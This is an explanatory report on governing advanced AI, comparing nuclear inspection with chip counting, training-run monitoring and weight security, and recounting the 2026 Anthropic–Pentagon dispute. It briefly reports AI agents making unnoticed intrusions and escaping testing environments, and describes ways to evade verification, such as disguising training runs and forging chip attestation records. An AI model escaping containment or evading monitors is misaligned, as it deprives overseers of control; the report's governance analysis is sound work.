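OpenAI has argued for an international agency since May 2023, when Sam Altman and two colleagues proposed one modelled on the IAEA. It would "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" (quoted in Regroup Playbook) and limit deployment. According to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026), Altman repeated the idea in New Delhi in February 2026 and added that the agency would need to respond quickly to change.

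On 19 October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed people familiar with the conversation in reporting that Altman had described three possible outcomes to his staff. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* (2026) summarises the report. In the first outcome, an agency like the IAEA inspects the developers. In the second, the main laboratories join an organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory, which supplies models to member countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, who had suggested something similar. In the third, one company becomes powerful enough through self-improving AI to cut its competitors off from computing power, or in Altman's phrase to "melt everyone else's GPUs".

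The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that Altman seemed to prefer the agency and called the third outcome terrible, but also said OpenAI could not risk falling behind its rivals. Inc. Russia adds that OpenAI's leaders intend to choose a position within a year, which is surprisingly slow given that the company had already publicly recommended an agency for three years.

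Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, also draw on older regimes in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now govern the danger from AI. Üzümcü's former organisation is an encouraging example in one respect, because its inspectors visit private chemical companies as well as government sites. By 2023 it had verified the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile. But Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

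In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to ban the technology without waiting for another warning shot. A ban would have to be a treaty to work, since a country that stopped alone would leave development to others. It would also have greater drawbacks than inspection, because everyone would give up any medicines or wealth the banned systems might have produced, and somebody would have to decide when it was safe to lift the ban.

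A plan from July 2026 addresses that last question. Its six authors, who include Thomas Larsen and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, imagine the United States and China agreeing to prevent AI systems from improving themselves at a runaway pace, with each country able to check the other. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that superintelligence arrives in this scenario in 2040, after a cautious decade of safety research. Kokotajlo's main argument in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) is that delay gives society more time to solve the problems. A delay is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but it requires at least as much trust between Washington and Beijing.

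### The United Nations

Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, according to Regroup Playbook. Singapore and Türkiye wanted conventions, Germany wanted compulsory testing and incident reports, and Finland and Norway led a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Twenty-two countries adopted the declaration, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), and Regroup Playbook later put the number of supporters at more than 30. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but wanted countries to start licensing developers immediately and exclude those that fail basic safety requirements.

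At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what the framework should contain, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, much as airlines do.

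According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, the summit did not try to produce a treaty or binding rules, and a UN official said the framework should help each country assess risks for itself. Many countries have little capacity to do so. Rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents, while poor countries have six. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

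The UN can claim a legitimacy that MacAskill's nine founders cannot. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at its first meeting on AI governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion of AI. But those countries do not train frontier models, and the two countries that matter most have been negotiating separately.

### Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in the White House's use of "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers. In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New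 AI Dialogue* (2026).

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could prevent a disastrous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack. Washington could warn Beijing only if it knew about the break-in, and OpenAI did not notice some of its agents' intrusions when they happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, says each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

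Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes beyond the November 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the vaguer Chinese account that Rediff quotes, Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent's version does not define "major" or include any way for either side to check the other. Bessent also said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The two presidents expect to meet next in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness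 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The nuclear precedent is a little more hopeful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, and agreed the first limits on their arsenals nine years later. Governments may not have that long to agree limits on AI.

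### Would the great powers submit?

Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, in the same week that he agreed to the talks with Xi. These positions are consistent, because a president can want to hear from a rival about accidents without letting foreigners decide what American companies may build.

Nuclear history supports the objection that great powers will not accept an authority above them. The Soviet Union refused one in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly by exempting the five strongest states from its main prohibition. But great powers have accepted limits from each other. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019 without an international agency having authority over either country. A similar deal on AI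 might restrain the two countries that signed it for decades, although the rest of the world would have no say in its terms.

Countries without frontier models still have some leverage. A Dutch company makes machines that every factory producing advanced chips needs, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. In a video message to the Barbados summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that developers should have to accept common security principles before selling in a market. That threat would be much stronger coming from the European Union than from Barbados. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) describes a plan by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and others for mid-sized economies to build advanced AI together. This would strengthen their negotiating position but add another competitor to the race.

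### An agency without an army

The IAEA cannot force its way into a building or arrest anyone. When it finds a violation, its board reports the country to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. Baruch wanted to remove that veto, and he was right that a rule without a penalty is weak. But the consultants of 1946 offered a reasonable answer by proposing a system in which a violation would be obvious early enough for other governments to act.

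With AI, there may be no such delay. A government that seized an enrichment plant would still have to make the material and build a bomb, whereas one that copied a finished model could use it the same day. MacAskill's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders is meant to restore the delay. It might work against a member that defects, but not against a country that trains its own model. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, tells Lenta.ru that checking compliance with a general ban is practically impossible. His claim depends on what inspectors could count, and data centres are much easier to find than software.

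A joint project also risks leaks. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a group of governments would find it hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading. Each additional member brings more people and computers that a spy could target.

### Too much power in one place

Altman, who wants an agency, also said in New Delhi that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". People who fear concentrated power may reasonably ask why a single world project would be safer. Its staff would control the most capable AI, with no competitor to expose their mistakes and no other country for a dissident to flee to. MacAskill lists the concentration and abuse of power among the main drawbacks of his scheme compared with well-regulated private development. He also thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian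 than a single democracy, because each member fears domination by the others and will demand safeguards.

This is plausible while the members remain roughly equal, but the United States would own 52 per cent of the project and host half of its data centres. If American officials took over those centres, the other founders would be relying on their switches.

An inspectorate would be much less dangerous to set up than a joint project because it would own no models. A government that captured it could obstruct foreign competitors and perhaps steal their secrets, which is a serious risk, but it would not gain control of a superhuman AI.

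## Whether AI can be counted and inspected as nuclear material can

A national or international AI agency can enforce a rule only if its inspectors can tell when somebody breaks it. Nuclear inspectors usually can, because building a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They track the material rather than the knowledge, since the basic physics has been public for decades. An AI inspectorate would need a similar ingredient to track.

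### Rare, hard to make and easy to detect

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and only about 1 per cent heavier. A modern enrichment plant separates the two by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. This separation is the main barrier to making uranium for weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. A typical power station needs uranium with 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb makers want 90 per cent or more.

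Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel. To use it in bombs, a country must dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel in a reprocessing plant and extract the plutonium. Few countries have enrichment or reprocessing plants. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation at characteristic energies, so an inspector with a suitable detector can often check the contents of a container without opening it.

### How the IAEA checks a country

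Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons first declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and hands over the designs of its plants. Inspectors compare each building with the drawings, looking for things like an extra pipe through which somebody could remove plutonium.

The plant's operator then keeps accounts of its nuclear material. If a storage area began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 35 kg, it should now hold 105 kg. If the operator measures 104.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. Some discrepancy is normal, because material sticks to pipes and scales are not perfectly accurate.

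To decide how large a discrepancy matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are larger than the amount in a finished weapon. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Critics think the figures are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, for making them about eight times smaller, or 1 kg of plutonium and about 3 kg of uranium-235.

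Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. An inspector closes a container with a numbered seal and checks on the next visit that the same seal is still there and intact. If the seal is broken, inspectors must measure the contents again, though a broken seal does not prove theft.

Inspectors read the accounts, count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They also wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can show how far somebody has enriched uranium. In 2003, dust from Iranian sites contained highly enriched uranium, which helped inspectors trace equipment that Iran had secretly imported.

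Even so, accounting cannot guarantee that nothing is missing. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan admitted that it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium that should have passed through its Tokai plant over 25 years, though it later revised the figure to 59 kg. Nobody has shown that any of it was stolen. The agency needs seals, cameras and resident inspectors at such plants because measurement alone would not reveal a careful theft.

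The five recognised nuclear powers accept far less inspection than other states. The IAEA inspects only facilities they volunteer, and they may withdraw material from its checks, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, are both among them. People who want "an IAEA for AI" to inspect these two countries are asking for more than either accepts for nuclear material.

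*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes AI thinkers for often confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks whether a country is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Arms control treaties let rival countries check each other, using methods that range from intrusive visits under the 1987 missile treaty to remote sensors that monitor for nuclear tests. Verification of an agreement between Washington and Beijing would probably resemble arms control verification.

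### Chips, data centres and power

Chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the level at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40 per cent of that in practice. Training would therefore take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds (10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴)), or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

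An inspector might therefore treat 29,000 chips as a significant quantity. Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because each can carry a serial number and none is left behind as residue in pipes. They also become obsolete within several years, whereas plutonium lasts for millennia, so a government would have to keep replenishing a secret stock of chips.

But nobody has kept such accounts from the beginning. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000, enough for almost five of these training runs. The wide range is as worrying as the central estimate, because nobody knew whether smugglers had moved a third of a significant quantity or more than ten.

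Data centres are harder to hide than chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the 29,000 chips would draw about 40 megawatts. A site with 200,000 of them would draw 280 megawatts and need large substations and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. The electricity company would also know how much power the site used. But power use indicates the size of an operation, not its purpose. Aluminium smelters also use hundreds of megawatts, and a data centre that answers customers' questions looks much like one that trains the next model from outside.

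A developer could also divide the work among several smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips more than searching for secret data centres, partly because better methods of distributed training will let developers train one model across many buildings. Frontier training runs are easy to find today because their owners have little reason to hide them. A ban would give them a reason, so the ease of finding runs today is poor evidence that inspectors could enforce a ban.

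### Weights, algorithms and people

The comparison with plutonium no longer holds once a developer has trained a model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, or can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than half an hour.

Material accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because a store that loses 8 kg is 8 kg short. It cannot reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original remains complete. Developers therefore have to prevent the theft. Some limit how fast data can leave their computers, which gives security staff time to notice a copy being made. At 10 megabits a second, a two-terabyte file would take more than eighteen days to copy.

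A stolen model still needs chips to run. The 2 terabytes would fill the memory of 25 H100s, so a criminal group with four eight-chip servers could run one copy. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of copies to hack computers, would take a data centre. Controlling chips therefore limits what a government or company can do with a stolen model at scale, but gives little protection against someone who needs only one copy.

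Nobody has to steal an open model, and *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. How soon a new ability spreads this way depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year in late 2024. In October 2025, using a broader index of benchmarks, it estimated an average gap of about three months. Neither estimate covers the models of 2026. Developers may also tune open models to do well on well-known tests, so the real gap could be longer than three months, though even a year is a short time for an inspectorate.

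Improvements in algorithms, the methods developers use to train models, are a problem because they reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after four years a task that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. It would need fewer than 400 chips instead of 29,000, and its power use would fall from 40 megawatts to half a megawatt, which a large office building might use. If bomb designs had improved at this rate for four years, the significant quantity of plutonium would have fallen from 8 kg to about 100 grams.

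Threefold is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that much of the gain appears only in large training runs. If so, a secret project with 400 chips would benefit less than the simple calculation implies.

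How much this weakens a fixed threshold depends on its purpose. If a regulator wants to know about the most capable current models, the 10²⁶ threshold may remain useful, because the leading developers will use what they save to train still more capable models. If the regulator wants to keep a particular ability, such as designing a virus, away from the public, it has to keep lowering the threshold, eventually far enough to cover small companies and university laboratories.

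Staff can also take methods with them when they leave. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, but Pakistan then needed years to build the plants. An AI researcher who changes employer may find the chips needed to use a method already installed. But staff can also expose violations that instruments would not detect. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret weapons plant in 1986 and spent eighteen years in prison for it. An AI agreement that relied on insiders to report violations would need to protect them much better.

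### What inspectors could test today

Locating a chip is fairly simple in principle. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a computer in Oregon fast enough to appear to be nearby. Nvidia built location software of this general kind in late 2025, but customers chose whether to install it. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, so inspectors would have to treat a missing reply as nuclear inspectors treat a broken seal.

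*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could immediately begin visiting declared data centres to count chips and install cameras. Several IAEA practices would carry over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, and comparing the inventory with suppliers' documents. No AI treaty yet gives anyone the right to carry out these inspections.

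AI inspection is harder than nuclear inspection in one respect, because counting chips does not show what they are being used for. If 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a civilian store, that alone is a reason for alarm. But 29,000 chips could all be where their owner declared them and still be used to train a forbidden model.

Researchers have several ideas for telling a large training run from the work of answering customers' requests. In a training run, thousands of chips work at nearly full power for weeks and constantly exchange results, whereas customers' requests rise and fall with the time of day. Power readings might therefore distinguish the two, though an owner could disguise the pattern with pointless calculations.

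A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would slow the connections between chips. A small group of chips could still answer questions, but thousands could not easily train a model together. Where no check gave enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The treaty cites American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a government inspector present. Slower connections would hinder reinforcement learning less than other training, because in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at problems, which is much like answering customers.

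A chip could also produce a signed record of the program it ran without revealing the program. Companies already sell hardware with a version of this feature, but in October 2025 academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail that forged such records with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a government that hosts its own chips would have. A treaty would therefore need hardware that is much harder to tamper with, or inspectors and cameras to stop anyone opening the case.

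Inspectors could also check a developer's description of how it trained a model. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud tested a method for this in 2023 on fairly small language models. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and inspectors use them to test whether the declared data produced it. This can expose false claims about a declared model, but it can't reveal a model that the developer never mentioned. To find one, inspectors would still have to account for the chips.

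These methods could support one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers that would do so, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It also acknowledges that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attacker. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws cautiously hopeful lessons from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other nuclear agreements. It suggests that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips might be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes a partial inspection system that governments could expand quickly if they later wanted a full one. This seems good advice, since a record of chip sales is much easier to start now than to reconstruct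 later.

### How much uncertainty a government will accept

Better instruments will not settle how much doubt about compliance to accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each side chose its number by political judgement, not scientific calculation, weighing the doubt that would remain against the risk that inspectors would spy. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

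The risk of spying may be greater with AI. An inspector who watches a training run closely enough to confirm it is legal might also learn how to copy it. Daley argues that AI analysis will increase this risk because it lets inspectors infer more from the same records, including things the host wanted to keep secret. If the two sides then agree to collect less, opponents at home can point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive checks.

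He therefore considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check the declarations against chip records. Neither country would have to stop training. The bargain could prevent some panic about a rival's secret project, but a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to join.

Panda and McKeon also think that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, though they want the technical work done before an opportunity arises. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, is a useful precedent. An AI version could begin at a data centre with no valuable secrets, where each country would try to fool the other's monitors.

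### The *Foreign Affairs* critique and the reply from chips

Panda made a broader case against the nuclear analogy in a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay with Christopher LaRoche, a scholar of international relations. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, carries it in Russian. They argue that admirers of the nuclear order exaggerate its success, and they credit much of that success to the cost of weapons programmes, luck and pressure from the superpowers.

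Panda and LaRoche also think AI is harder to govern than nuclear technology. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises their essay as saying that inspectors can account for nuclear material much better than for the components of AI, whose models people can copy, transfer and adapt. The essay also mentions that AI is privately owned and has many uses. No AI disaster has yet frightened governments as Hiroshima did. Panda and LaRoche doubt that the recent escapes from testing environments will sustain political pressure for long, because they have done no large-scale damage.

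The IAEA already inspects commercially owned nuclear plants in countries such as Japan, so private ownership does not prevent inspection. AI's many uses are a greater obstacle. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, so a treaty can restrict those two activities and still allow nuclear electricity. Klyman and Piliero observe that no comparable line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI.

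The best answer for supporters of the analogy is that only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Even Klyman and Piliero, who reject most of the nuclear comparison, accept that governments can control computing power. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed letting only countries with adequate domestic regulation hold powerful chips, according to Minval's text. This would base a treaty on a scarce ingredient, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear material.

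Chips do give inspectors something to count, and a country could not easily train a new frontier model in secret if other countries knew where most of the world's advanced chips were. But counting chips reveals little about models that already exist, so the reply does not answer the point about copying. It would also become less convincing if China learned to make enough advanced chips of its own, unless China let inspectors into its factories too.

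The analogy therefore works best for large training runs, where declarations, serial numbers, design checks, cameras and visits all have sensible AI equivalents. It does not extend to finished weights, and it weakens for any ability that better algorithms make achievable with a few hundred chips. Biological weapons are then a closer comparison, because a small laboratory can do dangerous work with ordinary equipment. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) warns that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and that this allowed countries to break it. The Soviet Union, for example, ran an enormous weapons programme after ratifying it.

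In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from October 2026, LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Counting is a good place to start. The American government could require its companies to register chips, report large training runs and protect model weights without waiting for China to agree. An international inspector would later need those records.

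## Whether a supplier may refuse the state: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can know exactly what a company has built and still be unable to get it on the terms it wants. This happened to the Pentagon in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let it use the Claude models for two purposes. The Pentagon responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from every business that works for the military, though it could have just bought another company's model. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about parts of the Pentagon's response.

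### From the contract to the ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the two cases, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Before March 2026 the Pentagon had not identified either limit as a supply-chain risk.

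In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense), ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

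Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. Amodei defended them by citing Claude's unreliability and gaps in surveillance law. From December to early March, he exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security and whose products agencies can exclude from their contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without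 the limits.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the second threat undermined the first, because a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. Both could be true, since a hospital may depend on a drug from a supplier it distrusts. But such a hospital would keep using the drug, while the Pentagon was threatening to stop using Claude.

### The ban and OpenAI's agreement

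Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He wrote that there would be "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out.

Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the announced ban would have stopped a bootmaker that supplies the army from using Claude for its accounting. It would also have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the military, from renting computers to Anthropic.

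Agencies obeyed at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, turned down a request to use Claude the following day. The legal paperwork came later. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

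OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of the ban. Under the terms it published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and intelligence work involving Americans' private information must follow existing surveillance law. These two restrictions mostly repeated existing limits on the Pentagon. After public criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from brokers. This is close to the first of Anthropic's exceptions, although the word "intentional" could still allow surveillance that officials call incidental.

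OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff. If so, OpenAI has more technical power over the Pentagon's use of its models than Anthropic had, which makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon mainly feared a supplier tampering with software. OpenAI had accepted the words "all lawful purposes" and had not spent weeks disagreeing with the Pentagon in public. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

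### Where the accounts differ

Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic maintains that it never tried to control particular operations, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it wanted restrictions beyond its usage policy. Both sides may be describing the same conversation honestly. Anthropic may have thought it was offering flexibility, while an officer facing incoming missiles would not want to call a company for permission first.

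They also disagree about a military operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify it as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael says an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in the operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

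The memo's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The company would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using. The government offered nothing to contradict this and dropped the claim.

The government continued to argue that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model before delivering it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, who feared that Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software". Anthropic could conceivably do this, and tests might not catch it, but the same is true of OpenAI and Google.

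### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the start of the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept defence orders it can fill, and to fill them before other customers' orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year.

This power is well suited to a shortage. If Anthropic had too few computers to serve everyone, the Pentagon could use the Act to be served first. But the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted it on different terms.

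The government has its best case if it orders the existing model and objects only to the contract. Judge Lin found that the two limits on the Pentagon's version of Claude were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so the Pentagon would be demanding the same product under a different licence. Under the Commerce Department's rules implementing the Act, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could say that its usage policy is one of its terms and that it has never sold Claude without limits. The Pentagon could answer that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery. The rules also let Commerce overrule a supplier's rejection.

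Forcing Anthropic to train a new model that no longer refuses certain tasks would be much harder to justify. The nearest precedent is from March 2020, when Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. That is a weak precedent, because GM had already agreed to build a medical company's existing design. Anthropic's researchers would have to create something new, and removing Claude's refusals would raise a free-speech objection that GM did not have. The Act probably lets the president demand the existing Claude, may let him set aside the contract terms, and probably does not let him order a retrained one. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court has decided these questions.

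### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth made separate designations under two statutes. Congress wrote the older one because it feared that foreign suppliers might put malicious code into military systems. Both require him to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in other ways:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
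|---|---|---|
| Year passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
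| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Notice and a chance to reply beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court that hears a challenge | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because separate rules determine which court hears each challenge. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in the case before her on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports.

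### The California ruling

Judge Lin held that Anthropic could not be a supply-chain risk under section 3252, because Congress wrote that section to address covert attacks by adversaries. Anthropic had stated its limits openly for months. She reasoned that if stubborn bargaining made a company a potential saboteur, the secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult as a risk.

Judge Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic engaged with the Pentagon "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. But its lawyers had told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter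 Claude whatever the contract said. The judge inferred that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company, so its refusal could not fully explain the punishment.

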